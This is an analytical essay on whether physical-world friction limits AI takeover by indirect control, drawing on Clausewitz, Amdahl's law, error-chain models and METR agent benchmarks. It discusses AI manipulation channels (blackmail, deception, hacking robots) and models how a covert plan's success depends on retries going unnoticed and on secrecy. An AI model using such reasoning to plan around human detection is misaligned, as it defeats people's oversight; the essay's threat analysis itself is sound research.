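# How physical-world friction limits what an AI system can achieve through indirect control

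## What the friction argument says

An AI system is software that can write, calculate, plan and send messages, but it cannot by itself carry a box, mix a chemical or mend a power line. To change the physical world, it needs machines it can control or people who will act for it, and someone else is in charge of nearly all of them. The friction argument holds that this dependence limits even a very capable system, because plans that rely on other people and machines run late, go wrong or meet resistance. The argument comes up most often in debates about takeover, where one or more AI systems gain power that humans can no longer reverse. Some writers conclude that takeover is out of reach. Others reply that friction would slow a capable system without stopping it.

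### Clausewitz on friction

The term "friction" comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian soldier and theorist of war. He first used it in a letter to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt (Watts, 2004, *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*).

Clausewitz describes friction in Book I, Chapter 7 of *On War*: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." His first example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey before night, four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and he is glad to arrive at all. Nobody is opposing him and none of these obstacles is serious, but there are enough of them to delay him,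 and no plan on paper would have listed them.

People add to the friction in an army, because every part of it consists of individuals and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Danger, physical exertion and chance make matters worse. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. In the next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz groups danger, exertion, information and friction in the narrow sense under a general concept of friction. This broad sense is the useful one for AI. It covers everything that makes a plan go worse in practice than on paper, including delay, error, breakdown, misunderstanding and resistance.

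Clausewitz thought friction could be overcome. He says a strong will overcomes it, though this wears down the army along with the obstacles, and a good general studies friction to overcome it where he can and to avoid expecting more precision than it allows. On this account, friction makes action harder more than it makes it impossible. The two causes he ranks highest, danger and exertion, would affect the people a computer program relied on, not the program.

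### Direct and indirect control

An AI system has direct control when it can command machines that carry out its instructions without anyone else's consent or help. Indirect control means getting physical effects through people or institutions, or through equipment that someone else owns and can withhold. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

A chatbot that advises a person is at the indirect end because it only produces words, which the reader may ignore, misread or put off acting on. An agent, which is a model that takes a series of steps by itself using software tools, is more direct if it has a bank account, because it can make a payment without asking anyone. But a supplier still has to accept the order, a driver has to deliver it, and the bank can freeze the account. A system that runs a plant is near the direct end because when it signals a valve to open, the valve opens unless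 it is stuck. Even so, the plant needs fuel, spare parts and repair crews from outside, and the owner can usually cut the power. The terms "direct" and "indirect" therefore describe the steps of a plan more accurately than they describe whole systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system that can describe an action in text cannot necessarily perform it. The system also needs access, either through tools, credentials and permissions or through a person who acts on its output. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they bring about. For example, a copy with read-only access to a database cannot alter it, even if the model can describe how.

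In the same paper, Sienicki and Sienicki caution that text alone can carry a good deal of influence if people rely on it, and that a system with no authority may still sway the person who has it. They also write that when a system moves from recommending an action to executing it, the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences can change, as can the chance for someone to review the action beforehand. An intermediary therefore slows the system down and gives people a chance to check what it does.

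### The argument step by step

The argument is compatible with highly capable AI systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the most capable models in late 2026 can finish computer tasks that take a person about a working week. According to OpenAI's own figures for October, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention, though work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

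With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system without a body or machines of its own can get physical effects only through intermediaries: people, institutions, or equipment that others own.
2. Each intermediary adds some delay, some chance of error or some chance of refusal.
3. Greater intelligence removes only part of what the intermediaries add.
4. Friction therefore limits the physical effects that the system can achieve.

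The first premise is close to true by definition, but it stops holding once a system owns enough machines. The second is hard to deny as long as "some" friction can mean very little. The added delay ranges from seconds for a bank transfer to perhaps a year for a building permit. Intermediaries also reduce friction. A courier firm, for example, delivers parcels more dependably than most of its customers could.

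The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Watts asked whether better sensors, networks and computers would remove friction from war, and concluded that they only move it from one place to another. He traces friction to three lasting sources. People can absorb and endure only so much. Relevant information is scattered across places, times and people's heads, so some of it is always out of reach. Combat is also nonlinear, so small differences can grow into large ones that no amount of computing power can predict. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had satellite images and radar aircraft that tracked vehicles over wide areas, yet in his judgement it met about as much friction as the German army did in France and the Low Countries in 1940, though he concedes that nobody has a good way to measure friction. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly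 argues that newer technologies, including autonomy, appear to reduce some aspects of friction but amplify others and may add new ones.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a planner far more able than any general. The human limits would be smaller for the planner, but they would remain for everyone it worked through. The planner could infer some missing facts, but not one that has left no trace it can access, such as whether a particular guard has called in sick. Nonlinearity makes forecasting harder for any planner, though one that forecasts badly may still do well by reacting quickly. Watts's cases all concern human organisations with better tools, so they are good evidence that technology has not removed friction for people, but weaker evidence about what a superhuman planner would face.

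The premise has firmer support for present systems. Clausewitz thought that officers get through friction by practised judgement about many small matters, and current models lag in judgement. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. This friction arises on a computer, before any physical step. But later models may close such gaps, and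 the third premise requires some of them to remain at any level of ability.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The fourth line of the argument covers two conclusions, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. The strong conclusion is that a system that depends on indirect control cannot cause a catastrophe. The weak conclusion is that it could, but the attempt would be slower, more likely to fail and easier to notice.

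The strong conclusion is much harder to prove than the weak one. It requires that friction defeat every plan open to the system, including plans that use few intermediaries and plans that take decades, so one workable exception refutes it. The weak conclusion requires only that the system cannot remove all the friction in its way. The premises as they stand support only the weak conclusion. That conclusion still matters a great deal, since extra months and visible failures give people a chance to respond, but its value depends on whether they do.

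Published versions of the argument emphasize different things. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* is mainly about pace. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI systems to solve robotics and then gather their own data from the world. The article objects that better algorithms cannot learn from data that do not exist, and that the robots needed to collect the data must first be built. Kevin Kelly's essay "Thinkism" also emphasizes delay. An essay by Adam Elkus focuses on the difficulty of commanding through other people, and scenario studies at RAND, an American research institute, give more attention to detection and resistance.

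### The list of channels

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, answer the friction argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a system that can reach users or the internet can pay, blackmail or trick people, or ask them for help. It can also do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It can take control of robots by hacking or by manipulating people, and AI companies might voluntarily hand over whole fleets. In their view, it might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

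They cite some precedents for indirect control. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of those users demanded it back, even though the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system without a body is harmless, but a weaker answer to the argument above. Nearly every item on the list is an intermediary, so the list is consistent with the first premise. It shows that channels exist, but not how fast, dependable or discreet they are. The precedents have the same gap. A prisoner who gives orders usually gives them to an organisation that already knows him. The parade crowd formed without any plan, so it is evidence that a system can reach people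 but little evidence that it can direct them.

The laboratory example is a stronger challenge to the friction argument because it involves fewer intermediaries. A plan with two helpers leaves few places where a person can delay, err or refuse. The remaining friction would be in the bench work, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that doing better on an information task does not establish that someone can carry out the work in a laboratory. The size of the gap between the two, and how fast a capable adviser could close it, are empirical questions, but the two camps mostly just assert opposite answers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody does the obvious calculation, which is to fix a system's abilities and its physical actuators and then estimate how long it would need to develop a given technology.

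### War and commerce

Friction also depends on a system's environment. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI succeeds because firms have good data and stable institutions, with shared standards, enforceable agreements and some consensus about what they want. He says war lacks these because enemies hide and deceive, wars are too rare and too different from one another to supply many training examples, and even people on the same side dispute the goal. He also assesses war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, such as well-defined inputs and outputs, clear feedback and a pattern that does not change quickly. He finds that war does badly on all of them except tolerance for error.

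Lindsay also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one time it had to work. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and Parnas mentions programmers being taken to navy ships by helicopter. A takeover attempt would face the same difficulty to the extent that nobody can rehearse it.

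Parts of the article are dated. Lindsay treats AI as automated prediction and calls artificial general intelligence science fiction. One of the eight conditions is that a task involve no long chains of reasoning, but failing this condition is no longer a reliable sign that models can't do a task. The points about scarce data and adaptive opponents depend less on the kind of model.

A system that sought indirect control quietly in peacetime would benefit from the institutions Lindsay credits, where payments clear and parcels arrive. He observes that shared institutions make subversion possible, though he adds that subversive conflicts tend to be drawn out and ambiguous. Friction would rise steeply once people recognised an adversary and began to freeze accounts, check identities and lie. Much of the friction a plan meets may therefore depend on how long it stays hidden.

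### Four kinds of limit

Friction can limit a plan's speed, size, reliability, and secrecy. Size means how large the plan's effect is, reliability means how likely the plan is to work, and secrecy means how long it stays unnoticed. Every later section uses these four terms to describe what a given source of friction does.

Speed, secrecy and reliability trade off against one another. A system that gives the same job to three contractors gains reliability but loses secrecy, because more people know something about the job. Waiting for a quiet moment protects secrecy but takes longer. A limit on speed alone may barely hinder a system with plenty of time. The strong conclusion needs a limit on size, or a limit on reliability so severe that no attempt has a realistic chance of success. Limits on speed and secrecy, and milder ones on reliability, are enough for the weak conclusion.

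Whether these limits protect people also depends on how much friction affects those trying to stop the AI system. Watts argues that the outcome of a war depends much more on the difference between the two sides' friction than on the absolute amount. Governments and companies that tried to stop an AI system would also have late reports, confused orders and reluctant staff. If friction delays a plan by six months, but the people who might stop it need a year to notice and agree on what to do, the delay has not helped them.

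## Delay: steps that thinking faster does not shorten

Some steps in a plan take a fixed amount of time, however clever the planner is. A parcel travels at the speed of the van, and a bacterial culture takes a night to grow. If a plan contains enough of these steps, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people will not finish it in a thousandth of the time. People on both sides of the debate accept this, but they disagree about how many of the slow steps a better thinker could skip.

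### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Thinkism* on his website The Technium in late 2008. He was replying to people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quotes, the system works out how proteins fold in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble into a tiny machine, which can build better machines. Kelly grants that an AI smarter than people could well exist by 2045, but he says "not much" would happen the next day.

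Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism does not speed up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations run quickly, but checking them against the real process takes as long as that process does.

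This is not enough to support Kelly's closing advice to relax. He accepts that AI would speed up science but doesn't estimate by how much. Part of the scenario he rejected has also happened. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success still depended on slow experimental work.

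### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967. The formula named after him shows how much a slow step matters:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, does not change. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

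Yudkowsky and Soares accept this much. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse gives p = 2/3 and s = 10, so S = 1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5, and the trip takes an hour and twelve minutes. The hour in the shop remains, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast.

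The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the nine years to about 33 days and the whole project to about thirteen months, a 9.2-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than ten times faster, because the experiments would still take a year.

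Better thinking might shorten the slow part, which the law treats as fixed. If it divides the time spent on experiments by k, the formula becomes S = 1/((1 − p)/k + p/s), and the maximum speed-up rises to k/(1 − p). Halving the time spent on experiments in the ten-year project therefore doubles the maximum from 10 to 20. Once thinking is very fast, any further speed-up depends almost entirely on k. Kelly and his critics in effect disagree about how large k can get.

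### Using thought to save experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares think it can get very large, and they list several ways for a better thinker to save time on experiments.

The simplest way to avoid a delay is to reuse old data, since earlier observations may already contain the answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known since the 1980s about this part of the bacterial immune system, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. *Think Twice* (2013), an earlier reply to Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. In both cases, people lacked the idea. Both examples were chosen with hindsight, though, so they do not tell us how many of today's open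 problems are similar. Reusing data also fails when nobody has recorded the relevant fact.

A researcher can also replace a slow test with a quick one that gives nearly the same answer, for example by using cells in a dish instead of a live animal. But someone must first check that the quick test predicts the slow test's result, and that check takes as long as the slow test. For a drug against ageing, it could take decades. Once researchers trust the quick test, they can use it in later projects.

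Running many tests in parallel can make up for poor reliability. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the majority result of five tests is right 94% of the time, and with enough equipment the five take no longer than one. But five tests on the same contaminated sample will probably all be wrong. Parallel testing also doesn't help when each experiment's design depends on the previous result.

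Combining tests means changing several things at once and working out afterwards which change did what. Statisticians already do this, and with eight well-chosen runs they can estimate the separate effects of seven factors, as long as the factors do not interact much. Yudkowsky and Soares compare combining tests to the design of space probes, which engineers pack with experiments because launching another is so expensive. A better analyst could cope with messier data, but if two possible causes always change together, no analysis of that data can separate their effects.

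The last option is to skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Covering every possibility is easy when there are only two, but a device that depends on ten unknown facts, each with two possible answers, would have to work in 1,024 situations. Even then, it would fail if the truth were something its designer had not considered.

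### General relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares support their reply with two historical cases. One is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicts how much the Sun bends passing starlight. They say testing the theory on new data took eight years, until the solar eclipse of May 1919. In their view, the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an old puzzle about Mercury's orbit.

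The eight years count from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction that was half the correct size. He reached the correct figure in November 1915 with the final form of the theory, three and a half years before the measurement. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (Crispino and Paolantonio, 2020) describes how rain ruined an earlier attempt in Brazil in 1912, and war and cloud ruined others in 1914. A successful measurement would have contradicted the value Einstein was predicting at the time. He corrected it without one, by working on the theory, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

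The history of Mercury's orbit also supports them, though less neatly. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of general relativity against this figure in 1913. The draft accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds, but Einstein kept working on it and did not mention the result.

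Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, suggests why Einstein kept his draft equations even though they gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit. He had made mistakes in a related calculation about rotation, including a wrong sign, which led him to believe that the draft had passed that test. He probably hoped that further terms would correct the Mercury figure too. He found the mistakes in autumn 1915, abandoned the draft equations and obtained all 43 arcseconds in November. Mercury's orbit had been evidence against the draft for two years, and a more careful thinker might have saved much of that time.

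Old data did not always help. The Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich looked for the bending of light in photographs that the Lick Observatory in California had taken at eclipses between 1901 and 1908. According to Crispino and Paolantonio, he could not reach a conclusion. The photographs had been taken to search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and they had short exposures and small fields of view, with the Sun off-centre. New data could also mislead. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) recounts that one astronomer thought measurements from the 1918 eclipse had definitely ruled out Einstein's prediction.

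Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day, using clocks on satellites. That may be true of the test itself, but it leaves out the time needed to develop rockets.

Their other case is the Human Genome Project, which they say was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. On these figures, the whole project went only about 1.15 times as fast as planned. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This late acceleration is stronger evidence, because it shows that better tools can remove a bottleneck. But it came after eleven years of work, and the figures do not show how much of that time was spent thinking rather than building and testing machines. The project also suited parallel work, because different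 laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time, whereas a study of how an animal ages has to wait for the animal to grow old.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or land adds to production, and the answer depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence and lists five factors that can limit what more of it achieves:

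- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, materials and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days.
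- Constraints from humans, such as laws, rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects AI systems to find ways around many of these limits over the years, though not around physical laws. An AI system might, for example, develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator.

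Thinking can shorten medical trials indirectly, by producing better drugs. Amodei says much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. A better drug is therefore quicker to test, although doctors still have to wait for the effect to appear.

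Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much unavoidable waiting this implies. If thinking became 100 times faster but research as a whole became only ten times faster, waiting that nobody could shorten would make up about 9% of the original time. Research as a whole could become 100 times faster only if there were no such waiting.

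These estimates are for an AI that respects human laws and institutions. A hostile system would not wait for a regulator's approval, so these constraints would delay it less, at least while it stayed hidden.

Some critics think Amodei underrates intelligence. RobertM, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026) that minds far beyond the human level could get around what look like fundamental bottlenecks. A commenter on Amodei's essay questions how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, since AI systems could put more intellectual work into each one than civilisation has put into any topic. Others note that people differ a lot in intelligence even though all human brains run on about 20 watts, so the point where more intelligence stops helping may be far away.

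Amodei told the journalist Ross Douthat in a February 2026 interview that a game like chess or Go rewards very high intelligence, but that in the real world "you just have to try things". A commenter quotes the interview under RobertM's post.

The critics are right that nobody can rule out a shortcut in advance, but this does not show that one exists for any particular problem. One commenter suggests that a good enough mind would need few experiments, since the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others reply that you cannot work out what is in the world from those laws alone. A mind that knew them perfectly would still need some information about dogs to say anything useful about one. The critics' case is therefore stronger for problems like general relativity, where a few equations explain a great deal, than for biology, where many details have to be observed.

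### A model in charge of a laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports some actual cycle times from a trial by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The researchers connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using cell extract instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

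The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, from a previous published best of $698, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. The result was partly specific to the test protein. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, the mixture produced only six in amounts that showed up clearly on a standard test.

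GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff both contributed to the improvement. The staff wrote the instructions for the machines, prepared and loaded materials, and fixed problems with the ingredients. After the third round, they improved the cell extract and the DNA encoding the protein, and gave the model internet access, analysis software and the paper that reported the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the model took three rounds to set the new record once it had these resources. Because the materials and the model's resources changed at the same time, the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

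A single reaction usually took about 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six in a row would take about five days, less than 3% of the six months. The last three rounds were faster but still took two months, or about 20 days each. Most of the time must have been spent on the work around the reactions, such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems.

This suggests that a laboratory could go much faster before it reached the limit Kelly describes. If everything except the reactions were instantaneous, six rounds would finish about 36 times sooner. But much of that gain would have to come from more machines and less manual work, which faster thinking alone would not provide. The trial was also an easy case, because the reactions took less than a day or so, the laboratory could run thousands per round, and success was measured by a single number. Experiments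 on ageing or long-term disease would leave much less room to save time.

### Which delays thought can shorten

An AI system that reasons better can save time when existing data contain the answer, when researchers know that a quick test predicts a slow one, or when it can choose more informative experiments and so needs fewer rounds. It must still wait for any result that it cannot predict and needs before it can plan the next step. If a project requires n such results in sequence and each takes time t, the project takes at least n × t. Better reasoning can reduce n, and better equipment can sometimes reduce t.

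A system could also save time by skipping a test and acting on its best guess, but this makes the plan less reliable. That risk can be worth taking in ordinary research, where a failed attempt may waste only some materials. It is much less worthwhile in a takeover attempt, where the system might get only one chance, especially if the plan has many steps that could go wrong.

Experimental delays matter most for plans that need new science. A plan that uses existing technology may need few experiments, but it may still have to wait for deliveries, permits, or someone to build robots and factories. These delays limit how fast a system can act, but they do not by themselves limit how much it could eventually do.

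## Error: how small failures add up over a long plan

Small chances of error add up over a long plan, so a planner that does nearly everything right can still fail more often than it succeeds.

### The chain model

The simplest estimate assumes that a plan has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and that the plan fails if any step fails. The plan then succeeds with probability p^n. With 20 steps and a 95% chance of success at each, the plan has a 36% chance of success (0.95^20). Raising that to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.7% at every step.

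Retrying failed steps makes the plan much more likely to succeed. If the planner can attempt each step twice, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The 20-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975^20, or about 95%.

This assumes that the only consequence of a failure is another attempt. Suppose that other people notice half of all first failures and end the plan whenever they do. A step now succeeds either at the first attempt (0.95) or after a failure that nobody noticed (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.024). The chance of success is then about 0.974 per step and 59% for the whole plan. If people also noticed half of all later failures, even unlimited retries would raise the plan's chance of success by less than one percentage point.

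The same calculation for other rates of notice gives:

| Share of first failures that others notice | Chance that the 20-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 59% |
| All | 36% |

The harm an error does depends largely on whether the planner can try again unobserved. A program that crashes on the planner's own computer sets it back a few seconds, while a forged order that a clerk reports to the police may end the whole plan. Errors mainly limit reliability, and a planner can recover some of it by making more attempts, but these take time and make the plan harder to keep secret.

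### What the chain leaves out

In the model, errors are independent, but real errors often share a cause. In an extreme case, the planner has a 95% chance of understanding the situation correctly, and all 20 steps work if it does and fail if it doesn't. Each step still has a 95% chance of success, but now the whole plan does too. Retries don't help in this case, because they repeat the same mistake.

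AI agents show some of this pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, for an overall average of 50%. A second try would raise that to 75% if failures were independent, but with this pattern it reaches only 58%, and no number of tries could raise it above 67%. Correlated errors make a long chain more likely to succeed than p^n suggests, but they make retries less useful unless the planner changes its approach.

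The chain also has only one route, but in practice a planner whose supplier refuses an order can go to another supplier. If two independent routes each work 80% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one works. Some steps, however, have no substitute, as when only one firm makes the necessary machine.

A planner that knows its own error rate can also look for plans with few steps. Five steps with a 90% chance of success each will all succeed 59% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 steps at 95%. The plan with two laboratory helpers benefits from having few steps, but it is easy to undercount them. "The helper makes the compound" is listed as one step but may involve fifty operations at the bench, so its estimated chance of success should be far lower than that of a step like sending an email.

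### How far ahead a planner can see

Some errors come from events that no planner could have foreseen. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos theory limits what any mind could predict, even one whose cognitive ability is limited only by the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until it makes the forecast useless.

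AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Nobody can launch a pinball more precisely than that, so greater intelligence doesn't help predict the bounces that follow. AI Impacts suggests elsewhere that a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over people if they were already close to the limit of what is possible in many important skills, perhaps with help from narrower AI tools, but that people far below that limit would be at a serious disadvantage.

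Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much for plans. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more a planner can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay written in reply, accepts that chaos limits what such a system could do but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity.

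Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring the error back to one millimetre. The error would never exceed five millimetres, however long the game went on, and the player would only need to predict one bounce ahead.

To do this, the player must see the ball, be able to push it, and act before the next bounce. Indirect control makes all three harder. If an error doubles every day, a planner that corrects it daily keeps it from more than doubling, while one that hears from its contractors once a week lets it grow 128-fold between corrections. Slow feedback therefore makes a plan less accurate as well as slower. The critics are right that a planner rarely needs to see far ahead, but their reply works best for a system that already has quick and dependable control, and according to the friction argument, an AI acting indirectly would lack that control.

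Much of what a plan depends on isn't chaotic. Firms and factories have routines that shrink errors before they grow, such as sending a replacement when a parcel goes missing. Although chaos strictly limits certain predictions, it only loosely limits what a planner can achieve.

### Good-enough plans

Limited computing power would cause errors even if the planner had perfect measurements. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how any material behaves. But describing 28 electrons exactly, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, takes about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So physicists use approximations, and even good ones can give a value for a basic property of a simple crystal that is off by several per cent.

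In planning, too, a good solution can be much easier to find than the best one. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through a large number of cities, but there are fast methods that guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. A planner with limited time should usually take such a route rather than keep searching. If it is hiding its plans, it has another reason to stop early, because heavy computing costs money and someone may ask what the computing is for.

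A takeover plan wouldn't have to be the best possible plan, but it would need room for mistakes, such as spare parts, extra time, and points at which the planner can check progress and change course. This need counts against scenarios in which an AI system designs an entirely new technology without experiments and it works the first time. It counts much less against plans that use familiar methods and can absorb a few errors.

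### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

The chain model can be compared with measurements of how AI agents cope with longer tasks. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

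Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. If T50 is that horizon, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

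S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

This is the chain model with many small steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

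The measured gap tends to be wider than that. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR found horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. Under Ord's model, its 80% horizon would be more than five hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours, while Naam reads METR's chart as showing four.

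These ratios call for some caution. METR (2026) notes that it does not estimate the two horizons independently. Its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans thirty minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two. This may explain part of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, since its 80% horizon falls within that range. Both of Mythos Preview's horizons lie well above it.

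### Failure rates that fall

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on, which one can write as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

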